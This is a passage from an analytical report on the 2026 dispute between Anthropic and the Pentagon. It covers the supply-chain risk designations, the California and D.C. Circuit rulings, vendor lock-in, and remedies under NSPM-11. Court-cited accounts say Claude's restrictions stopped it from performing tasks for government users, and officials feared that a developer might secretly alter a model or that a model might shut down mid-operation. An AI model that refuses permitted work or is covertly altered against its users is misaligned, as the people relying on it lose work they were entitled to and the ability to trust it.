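Defence ties did not simply make developers compliant. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on classified networks and the first to build custom models for national-security customers, yet it did not sign. OpenAI, which had held back from classified work because it thought its safeguards weren't ready, signed on the day Anthropic was banned.

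Four companies are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in many other ways, including how central safety was to each one's founding. Close ties can also give a developer more bargaining power. The Pentagon was already using Claude and would struggle to replace it, so Anthropic had some reason to think that its refusal would influence the Pentagon, whereas a newcomer had to offer something to start working with it.

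Anthropic's ties to defence customers may have weakened its limits before its final refusal, and less visibly. Its policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial one before the dispute, and it gave up most of the remaining limits during the talks. A company with no defence customers would have had little reason to write a looser policy. The looser policy may have been justified, since an intelligence agency has legitimate needs that an ordinary customer doesn't. But looking only at the final refusal seems to understate how far Anthropic moved.

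Google, usually counted among the three firms that gave in, also refused some military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. The Pentagon still signed the classified agreement with Google two months later. A firm that declines to build a particular weapon leaves the Pentagon free to ask another firm, whereas Anthropic wanted to limit what the Pentagon could do with a model it was already using. A developer with defence ties may still be able to decline such projects with little consequence, provided it does so before signing.

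## Excluding a developer from defence work, and what the courts decided

Anthropic's refusal set off several government actions in less than a week. They applied to different people under different powers, and the courts have treated them differently, so referring to them all as "the ban" can be misleading.

The Pentagon's mildest measure was to stop buying from Anthropic. It cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and Anthropic has never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. If the Pentagon had done nothing more, Anthropic would have lost one customer.

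President Trump went further on the afternoon of 27 February, ordering every federal agency in a Truth Social post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies that already relied on it, like the Pentagon, six months to stop, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the changeover. Civilian agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the government's personnel office obeyed within days.

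A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced a ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic, even on matters unrelated to defence. In the same post he told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he made the formal designations on 3 March under two statutes. No American company had received that label before, according to Quartz (2026).

Suppose a firm that makes aircraft parts for the Pentagon also uses Claude to answer questions from its civilian customers. If the Pentagon cancels its contract with Anthropic, nothing changes for the firm. Trump's order doesn't affect the firm either, because the firm isn't an agency. A designation stops the firm from using Claude in its military work but not in its customer service. Only Hegseth's ban would make the firm stop using Claude altogether.

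### The two statutes

In 2010 Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 because it worried that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 added 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which is broader in most respects. Both laws allow an official to exclude a supplier based on risk, without proving that it has done anything wrong.

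Under either statute, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires the Pentagon to consult procurement officials and notify Congress.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | An agency's information technology more generally |
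| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or to "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required beforehand, unless the need is urgent |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

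The two cases depended largely on the difference between an adversary who subverts a system and "any person" who manipulates a product. The first sounds like a spy or a saboteur, while the second could be almost anyone who makes a product.

### The California ruling of 27 August

Judge Lin reviewed Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation together, and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

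To win on that point, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still defeat the claim by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. It did not contest the deterrent effect, but argued that the case was about a contract and involved no speech. Lin answered that a company that publicly explains its position on a matter of great public importance is speaking, even if it is also bargaining.

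Lin relied on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and its "sanctimonious rhetoric". In the four-page memorandum that gave the formal rationale, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. By then, Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

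The government replied, reasonably, that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that officials acted against it only when it refused the contract term. Lin rejected this argument, citing a filing in which the government said it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. She read this as a concession that officials would have acted against the company even if it had signed.

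That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, under which signing would have saved it. But the filing is awkward for the government on either reading. If signing would have removed the danger, the danger was not secret sabotage, and if signing would have changed nothing, the refusal to sign does not explain the designation, unless the refusal was itself the evidence that Anthropic could not be trusted. The government ended up arguing something close to that last point. It had dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach into a running model and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic.

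Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it. A government can need a supplier it distrusts, so the two positions are not strictly incompatible, but it would make little sense to force a suspected saboteur to keep delivering software. The positions conflict less if officials worried only that Claude would refuse orders, since Hegseth wanted to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions.

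On due process, Lin found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before it was punished, and that no urgency justified skipping this step. The letter Anthropic received on 4 March gave it thirty days to appeal a decision already in effect, and the Pentagon disclosed the supporting documents only after the company sued.

Finally, Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, and the government conceded that it had made procedural errors. Nothing in the record described what less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. Section 3252 also gives the Pentagon no power over other agencies, or over contractors' business outside the covered systems.

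Lin set aside the designation, made her March injunction permanent and refused to pause the ruling even briefly, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority. Lin also left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, was the only outside party to file a brief on the government's side in the Washington case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical vendor reserves control over lawful uses. This is a serious argument for changing vendors, but a much weaker one for telling an aircraft-parts maker what software to use for its civilian customers.

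### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The § 4713 designation went directly to a panel of three appeals judges in Washington. In April they declined to suspend it while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that even setting aside "all the crazy rhetoric" and the fear of a kill switch, the Pentagon would still be left with an unpredictable model.

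In September the panel ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Their reasoning starts from the words of the statute. They took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. Neither word implies a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, so it controls the product's design in a way that denies some of its functions. The definition therefore depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.)

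Anthropic cannot alter a model once it is deployed, but the majority reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. It also found that past events supported the Pentagon's concern. Katsas wrote in the opinion that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", and that a recent dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Press reports in the record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

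Lin had examined much of the same history and thought it mattered little, because the refusals at the public health agency came from the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The courts differed partly because they deferred to the Pentagon to different degrees. Katsas and Rao asked whether the Pentagon had adequate support for a prediction about national security, and they thought judges owed it "more deference" on that question. They accepted the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an important operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

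The court was similarly deferential on whether Hegseth had to look for milder measures. It held that he could make "a clean break" and did not have to review every use of Claude by every contractor. It also held that any error in failing to warn Anthropic in advance was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case and lost, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. An agency that already intends to reject a supplier's response can therefore skip the advance warning at little legal risk, as long as it invites a response later.

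The majority agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the designation did serious harm, but they saw no causal link between the advocacy and the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the argument, which is mostly a timeline. Anthropic spoke out on safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and the Pentagon gave it a larger role. Amodei published his essay in January, and the talks continued. Hegseth acted only when the talks broke down over the contract term. Katsas treated the insults in Hegseth's post as rhetoric accompanying a complaint about doing business.

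The timeline is weaker evidence than either court took it to be. Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same public statement, so the punishment that came the next day could have been for either. Hegseth's ultimatum, two days before that statement, is better evidence for Katsas's view because it tied the designation to the contract. The best evidence for Lin's view is the breadth of the other measures, because a government that only wanted a more cooperative vendor had no need to forbid contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

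Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She considered only the statute because, in her view, it did not authorise the designation. At the May hearing she had said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent she read "manipulate" alongside the neighbouring terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that together they describe subversive acts carried out by deception. She thought the law's history also pointed to "nefarious actors", whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract.

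The text partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one verb and wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary", which favours the majority. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list, and readers normally take a catch-all to cover the same kind of thing as the items before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

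The bigger problem for the majority is that its definition seems to cover every frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. As OpenAI describes them, its safety filters give it a more direct way to "deny" a function than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon must still find that an exclusion is necessary, but the court reviewed that finding so lightly that OpenAI is protected mainly by the Pentagon's goodwill. Henderson similarly argued that whichever company replaces Anthropic must accept Hegseth's demands or risk a designation of its own.

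### What remains in force

Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over § 4713 designations, so Lin could not review that one. Appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit. The D.C. Circuit judges said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower definition in § 3252. The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, but each decided that question only for the actions before it.

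| Action | Who must comply | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled contracts | The Pentagon and Anthropic | Lawful |
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on dealings | Companies that do business with the military | Blocked |
| § 3252 designation | The Pentagon and its contractors, for national security systems | Set aside |
| § 4713 designation | The Pentagon and its contractors, for the Pentagon's information systems | In force |

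The Pentagon therefore still excludes Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies may use it, and contractors may use it in their other business.

The boundary is less clear for a contractor whose programmers use Claude to write code for a Pentagon project. The Justice Department told Lin that the § 3252 designation did not forbid this, even when the code was for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But that designation no longer exists. Contractors had separate duties under § 4713 even while Lin's injunction protected them from the other measures, as the law firm A&O Shearman explained in *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products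 entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Hegseth's blocked ban would have required contractors to do so.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority's rule "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

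Three cases are a small sample, and confident forecasts about this dispute have already been wrong. On 2 March, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the designation political theatre that would not last. That was right about § 3252, but the § 4713 designation has now lasted nine months. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. Neither side has announced a settlement.

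### What a developer risks by refusing

A developer that refuses a Pentagon term can expect to lose the contract and has no legal grounds to challenge that. Since September it also risks a § 4713 designation, which would shut it out of the Pentagon's systems even when another company is the prime contractor. Because frontier developers mostly reach those systems through other companies' products, this could close nearly the whole defence market to it. An honest motive is not a legal defence, and the developer may be able to object only after it has been designated. Other agency heads could also use the statute for their own systems.

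After Lin's ruling, the government looks much less able to impose wider penalties, such as ordering all agencies to drop a company or telling contractors to shun it. A developer that refuses the government's demands is therefore less likely to lose its other customers for long. But Lin took four weeks to suspend Trump's order. Many agencies had already removed Claude by then, and her injunction did not require them to bring it back.

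Refusing in public can anger officials and turn a contract dispute into a political one. On Lin's account it did so here, since she thought the government would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it. But Anthropic's public criticism also gave it a successful retaliation claim. A developer that refuses privately has no obvious speech to defend, so it would have to fight a broad ban on procedural and statutory grounds alone. Neither public nor private refusal offers much protection against a § 4713 designation, because the Pentagon can cite the refused term as its reason.

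Other companies seem more likely to notice the danger than the protection. The trade associations led by TechNet told the courts that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. The September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. In March the law firm Willkie suggested in *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that companies weigh the risks before entering negotiations with the Trump administration. These predictions come from lawyers and lobbyists whose clients want fewer restrictions, and they are hard to check because a company that decides to keep quiet leaves little evidence of it. If the predictions are right, future refusals will mostly happen in private or before talks begin, and the public will learn less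 about what the Pentagon asks developers to allow.

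## Government dependence on a few model vendors, and lock-in

When Hegseth ordered the military to stop using Claude in February 2026, no other company's models were running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. By early March, American forces were using Claude in the war on Iran. The episode is a good test of how locked in a government can become, because the Pentagon was leaving a vendor whose model it was using in a war.

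A customer is locked in when the burden of changing supplier outweighs the gain. That burden, called the switching cost, includes everything the customer must pay for, redo or go without to move. A hold-up happens when a supplier raises its demands once the customer can't easily leave.

Suppose an agency pays vendor A $20 million a year, and vendor B offers an equally good model at the same price. If moving to B would cost $30 million, A could charge almost $50 million for the coming year before the agency would save money by leaving. If the agency has already installed and tested B's model, so that moving costs only $2 million, A can charge at most $22 million. If A's model is also worth $5 million a year more to the agency, A can add that to either figure. For a one-year contract, then,

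largest extra demand = S + Q

where S is the switching cost and Q is the value of the vendor's advantage over the next-best alternative. Over a longer contract the agency can spread S across more years, so A can extract less in each. The demand can also be a restriction on use, which the agency will tolerate if the restriction costs it less than S + Q.

### Where switching costs come from

Replacing the model itself can be quick. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a person close to Palantir as saying it is "simple to swap out the models." Most of the effort goes into changing what people have built around the old model.

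Staff write prompts by trial and error, and wording that works well with one model may work badly with another. Agents, models that carry out a series of steps using other software, are even harder to switch to a new model because a small difference at one step can spoil the later ones. By May, staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Google's Gemini was then the only model there. The Pentagon may have been building a new dependence on Google while it was moving off Claude.

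Evaluators must also test each replacement model from the start, because evidence that Claude handles a task safely is little evidence of how Grok will handle it. The replacement needs its own security approvals too. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that both arrived on 31 August. Adding them took more than eight months, even though the Pentagon wanted both products and had no dispute with their makers.

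The effect of staff habits on a switch between models is harder to estimate. Operators who have used Claude for months know which of its answers need a second look. Kahn fears that after a switch they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the different ones the new model makes.

Cloud services can also tie an agency to a model. If an agency keeps its data in one company's approved cloud and the model it wants is only available in another, it must move the data or do without the model. Low introductory prices make lock-in worse, because a developer can sell cheaply until the customer has built its work around the product and then charge more at renewal. When the Pentagon announced its classified agreements in May, Breaking Defense reported that it did not disclose how much, "if anything", it was paying the companies. Free access could save an agency money, but only if the agency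 has planned for the later price.

### Hold-up can come from either side

Anthropic's two restrictions had always been in its policy for the Pentagon, and the Pentagon asked for new terms, so Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit the usual pattern of a hold-up. Customers can also hold up suppliers. Anthropic had spent 18 months obtaining a facility clearance and had trained special models for national-security work. Those investments were worth much less without the government's business, so the Pentagon could demand more once Anthropic had made them.

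The Pentagon could fairly reply that it was negotiating a new deployment for three million people, and new deployments often come with new terms. Its fear of hold-up also makes more sense when applied to the future, because a vendor that behaves well in peacetime could add a restriction in the middle of a war, when the military would find it hardest to switch vendors.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

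Hegseth's announcement gave the Pentagon six months, until 27 August, to remove Anthropic's products. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove them within 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. She told commanders to start with systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, according to Alper (2026), *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*.

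Claude did not control any of these weapons. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to anything that could issue a weapon command. A source familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports and summarise what mattered.

Only Davies could grant exemptions. A unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk and show that its work was mission-critical and that "no viable alternative exists", which is close to proving that it was locked in. The Pentagon presumably expected some units to succeed, since it allowed exemptions to run past the deadline.

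In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, expected to need over a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products that forces were using in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Marine Corps moved faster. On 20 March, a Marine colonel said the Corps would not use Claude within Palantir's Maven system, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

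On 2 April Davies issued a second, almost identical memo that restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline to 29 September. She left out the earlier description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Judge Lin had suspended the main restrictions a week before, which may explain the omission. The Air Force then took until 21 May to pass the order on, in a document less than a page long.

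Contractors had a harder job, because they first had to find out where they were using Claude. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Software companies build on one another's products so often that a user may not know which products rely on Claude. For example, a firm that writes radar software might track its bugs with an online service whose search box sends text to Claude. The firm would have to report that use, but it would only learn of it by asking the service, which may have to ask its own suppliers.

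On 10 September Michael estimated that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the work in Maven had moved months earlier. The appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion on 25 September, Reuters reported, so the Pentagon had no legal reason to stop.

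No total cost appears to be public. Much of it was borne by contractors or was staff time, so even a Pentagon figure would probably be too low.

If Michael's forecast was right, the removal took about seven months, longer than Hegseth ordered but much shorter than the twelve months or more that some sources had predicted in February. That would suggest the Pentagon was less locked in than those sources thought, at least in the sense that it could leave the vendor.

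Whether it left without losing much is less clear. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had every reason to say so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. This sounds damning, but the official blamed features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents, and those would be missing whichever model it ran. (The complaint also suggests that many of the "agents" the Pentagon counted on GenAI.mil are fairly simple, and so easier to move.)

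The next removal will probably take longer than seven months. A chatbot that summarises reports is relatively easy to replace, since its users can read the new model's summaries and adjust. If agencies hand whole procedures to AI agents, fewer people will remember how to do the work by hand, and replacing the model will mean rebuilding and retesting each procedure.

### The exception for Mythos

While most of the Pentagon was removing Claude, one of its agencies was adopting a newer Anthropic model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, was using Mythos Preview by April, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The model, which Anthropic had not released to the public, reportedly had significant cyber warfare abilities.

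In late April the White House was drafting a wider exception, with guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Mythos. One source told Axios the plan was a way to "save face and bring em back in". In May officials said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model, and that the two sides were completing a classified contract, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

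The reason was that intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest Grace Blackwell chips to run the current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos also ran on older chips, so it was supposedly the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder. The Pentagon had signed agreements with eight companies three weeks earlier, but none of them offered a substitute for this purpose.

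The draft contract with the NSA reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and omitted the "any lawful use" language. Anthropic therefore seemed close to getting a limit much like one the Pentagon had rejected in February. The company's values had not changed in those three months, and the NSA's alternative to a deal was much worse than the one Hegseth believed he had.

This is some of the best evidence in the dispute that dependence leads the government to make concessions, but the account comes from unnamed officials and describes a contract that was not yet final. A ban on processing Americans' data may also be a smaller concession for an agency whose main targets are foreign.

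Anthropic's advantage may not last. The administration asked Congress for $9 billion, partly for data centres with the power and liquid cooling that newer chips need, and was moving another $800 million to buy computing capacity faster. Once agencies can run every developer's best model, Anthropic will have to compete on the quality of Mythos alone.

The government has not settled on a single policy towards Anthropic. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that officials were still discussing work on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts". Days later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A developer facing a divided government has some room to find a friendlier part of it, and Anthropic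 seems to have done so.

### Counting the alternatives

The May agreements appear to have increased the number of vendors on the Pentagon's classified networks from one to eight. The Pentagon called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but their businesses differ. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which now includes xAI, as Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) notes) train frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly supply cloud infrastructure. Nvidia is best known for chips, and Reflection is a newer start-up that Nvidia backs. An agency that needed a comparable substitute for Claude therefore had about three vendors to choose from.

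| | Classified networks | GenAI.mil (unclassified) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude | Gemini |
| May 2026 | Agreements with eight companies, three of them frontier developers; Claude still in use | Gemini |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok in use within Maven; about 10% of workloads still on Claude | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok |

An agreement also does not mean a model is ready to use. In May, some of the eight companies were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon did not say when their products would be available.

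The vendors may also fail together. Suppose that at a critical moment each vendor has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable for reasons of its own, such as a contract dispute or a faulty update, and that a shared problem, such as an outage at a cloud they all use, has a 2 percent chance of stopping all of them. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. With one vendor, the agency has no model 6.9 percent of the time. A second vendor cuts this to about 2.2 percent and a third to 2.0 percent. Going from three vendors to eight makes almost no difference, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared problem.

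Developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models may make some of the same mistakes or be vulnerable to the same malicious prompts. They could also refuse the same requests. If every developer adopted Anthropic's two limits, as the employees who signed the February letter wanted, the Pentagon could have many vendors and still be unable to buy a frontier model without them.

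Having several vendors helps the Pentagon resist a developer's demands much more than it protects against a failure in something the vendors share, such as a cloud provider. Two developers that rent from Amazon still compete with each other, so the Pentagon can use that competition to negotiate price or terms with either one, but it can't use them to put pressure on Amazon.

### Remedies, and what each does to leverage

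On 5 June President Trump signed a directive on military and intelligence uses of AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In it he blamed previous administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". This is only partly fair, because although US agencies began using Claude under President Biden, the Pentagon adopted a custom version in March 2025, under Trump, and still relied on it alone for classified work a year later. The directive includes some version of nearly every common remedy for lock-in.

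It gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly bring in the newest models from multiple vendors. A second vendor reduces S, the switching cost, only if the agency uses its model as well as signing a contract. Giving that vendor a fifth of the work, say, would keep its model authorised and staff familiar with it. Competition reduces Q as well. Michael told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic, because the lead changes every month and the Pentagon could have been stuck with a vendor that had fallen behind. With several vendors competing, a refusal by any one developer hurts the government less.

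Interchangeable interfaces would make moving between vendors cheaper. An agency can place a layer of software between its applications and the model, so that engineers change one connection instead of rewriting every program. Maven seems to have worked somewhat like this, which may be why its users moved early. However, the interface standardizes only how software sends requests to a model. Different models will still give different answers, so someone must adjust the prompts and repeat the tests. The company that owns the layer can also become hard to replace. The Pentagon replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok within months, but replacing Palantir would be much harder.

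NSPM-11 could reduce these remaining costs a little. It called for shared exchanges of data and models across agencies and for standard testing methods. If agencies accept one another's results, a new vendor won't have to pass the same test at each agency.

A government could also insist on holding the weights. It could then keep running the current model whatever the developer did, provided its licence allowed this or it was willing to break the licence. Anthropic already had no way to switch off a deployed Claude, so the practical gain there would be the ability to move the model to another cloud or retrain it. Retraining could remove the model's refusals, and with them most of the developer's remaining control. Each extra copy of the weights is also another target for thieves. The developer could still withhold its next model, since holding the current weights doesn't entitle the government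 to later ones.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, reduce dependence on vendors further. No vendor can withdraw them once they are downloaded, and several firms can compete to run and adapt the same one. Michael described open-source models as "a new effort" for the Pentagon. Such models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones, but they can help even an agency that never deploys them, because if an open model is nearly as good as the vendor's, Q is small and the vendor can't ask for much more than the cost of switching. Open models may also appeal to allied governments, which have less power over American vendors than Washington does.

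NSPM-11 allows agencies to develop their own AI where security or mission limits make commercial products unsuitable. A government-built model would remove the developer's leverage for the tasks it could do. But training one at the frontier would require scarce researchers and enormous computing capacity, and the agency would have to keep pace with companies that release new models every few months. The directive calls for secure computing facilities and a reserve of outside AI experts, which would help, but for now agencies are more likely to customise existing models than to build ones that match the best. An agency that succeeded might come to depend on its own laboratory, with no competitor to turn to if the work was poor.

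Contract terms are the cheapest remedy. A continuity clause could require the vendor to keep supplying the current model for a year after either side ends the agreement. An exit clause could require the vendor to hand over records and help staff move to a replacement. Claude's removal took about seven months, so a one-year clause would have covered all of it. Amodei had offered such help, but with a clause the Pentagon would not have had to rely on his goodwill. These terms could also protect the developer by setting out an orderly exit. But a contract probably can't stop an official from using a statutory power such as a supply-chain risk designation.

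### The clause against vendor control

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. Companies may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring (2026) expect the directive's principles to become contract requirements.

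It is unclear which developers would comply. Anthropic came close on technical grounds because it could not shut off Claude once it was running, but a usage policy that forbids some missions arguably "prevents use". OpenAI's arrangement may fit the rule even less well, because its control of the safety filters and its right to end the contract let it block or withdraw a system. OpenAI could argue that the government knew about the filters and approved them, but the White House text is unclear about whether approval excuses everything on the list or only modifications.

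The directive requires agencies, to the extent the law allows, to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. This applies even when the company is a subcontractor, which is how most frontier developers reach classified networks. One refusal might not count as a pattern, but a developer that refuses the same term in several negotiations could have trouble showing that its conduct isn't one.

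Agency heads may set up a process for granting waivers of up to a year where a relationship is necessary for national security, and must report each waiver to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. The permitted reasons include operational needs, testing and sharing threat intelligence, several of which could cover the NSA's use of Mythos. A waiver helps an agency that needs a supplier the administration dislikes, but the supplier then knows when the agency must decide whether it can do without the product. The supplier loses its leverage if the agency has found a replacement by then, but can otherwise ask for more.

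### Whether dependence protects a supplier

These remedies have a drawback for anyone who wants developers to be able to refuse. A government that depends on a company harms itself by punishing it, so dependence discourages punishment as well as weakening the government's bargaining position as a customer. In the earlier calculation of what a developer loses by refusing, dependence would lower p, the chance of a broad and lasting punishment. Adding vendors protects the Pentagon against hold-up, but it also reduces the harm the Pentagon would do to itself by punishing the next developer that refuses.

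There is some evidence that the government depends on its model vendors. Trump ordered most agencies to stop using Claude immediately but gave the Pentagon, which relied on it, six months. Davies allowed exemptions, and Wiles protected the NSA's access. Dependence also helped Anthropic in court, where Judge Lin cited the continuing talks about Mythos as inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software.

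Dependence on Claude did not stop the government from penalizing Anthropic, but it did soften how officials carried out the penalties. The government announced them when Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks, and they were harsher than anything it had done to an American technology supplier before. Hegseth may have thought that Claude would be easy to replace. He may also have seen the dependence as the problem and wanted to end it before it grew, in which case being hard to replace made Anthropic a target as well as giving it leverage.

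An agency that can't do without a model will hesitate to punish its developer for overcharging or hiding a dangerous fault, just as it will hesitate to punish an honest refusal. Courts, by contrast, can examine why the government acted. Congress could also forbid retaliation against developers that refuse a contract term, while leaving agencies free to buy from someone else. This would let the Pentagon reduce its dependence without leaving developers so exposed.

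## Compelling a developer to supply: the Defense Production Act

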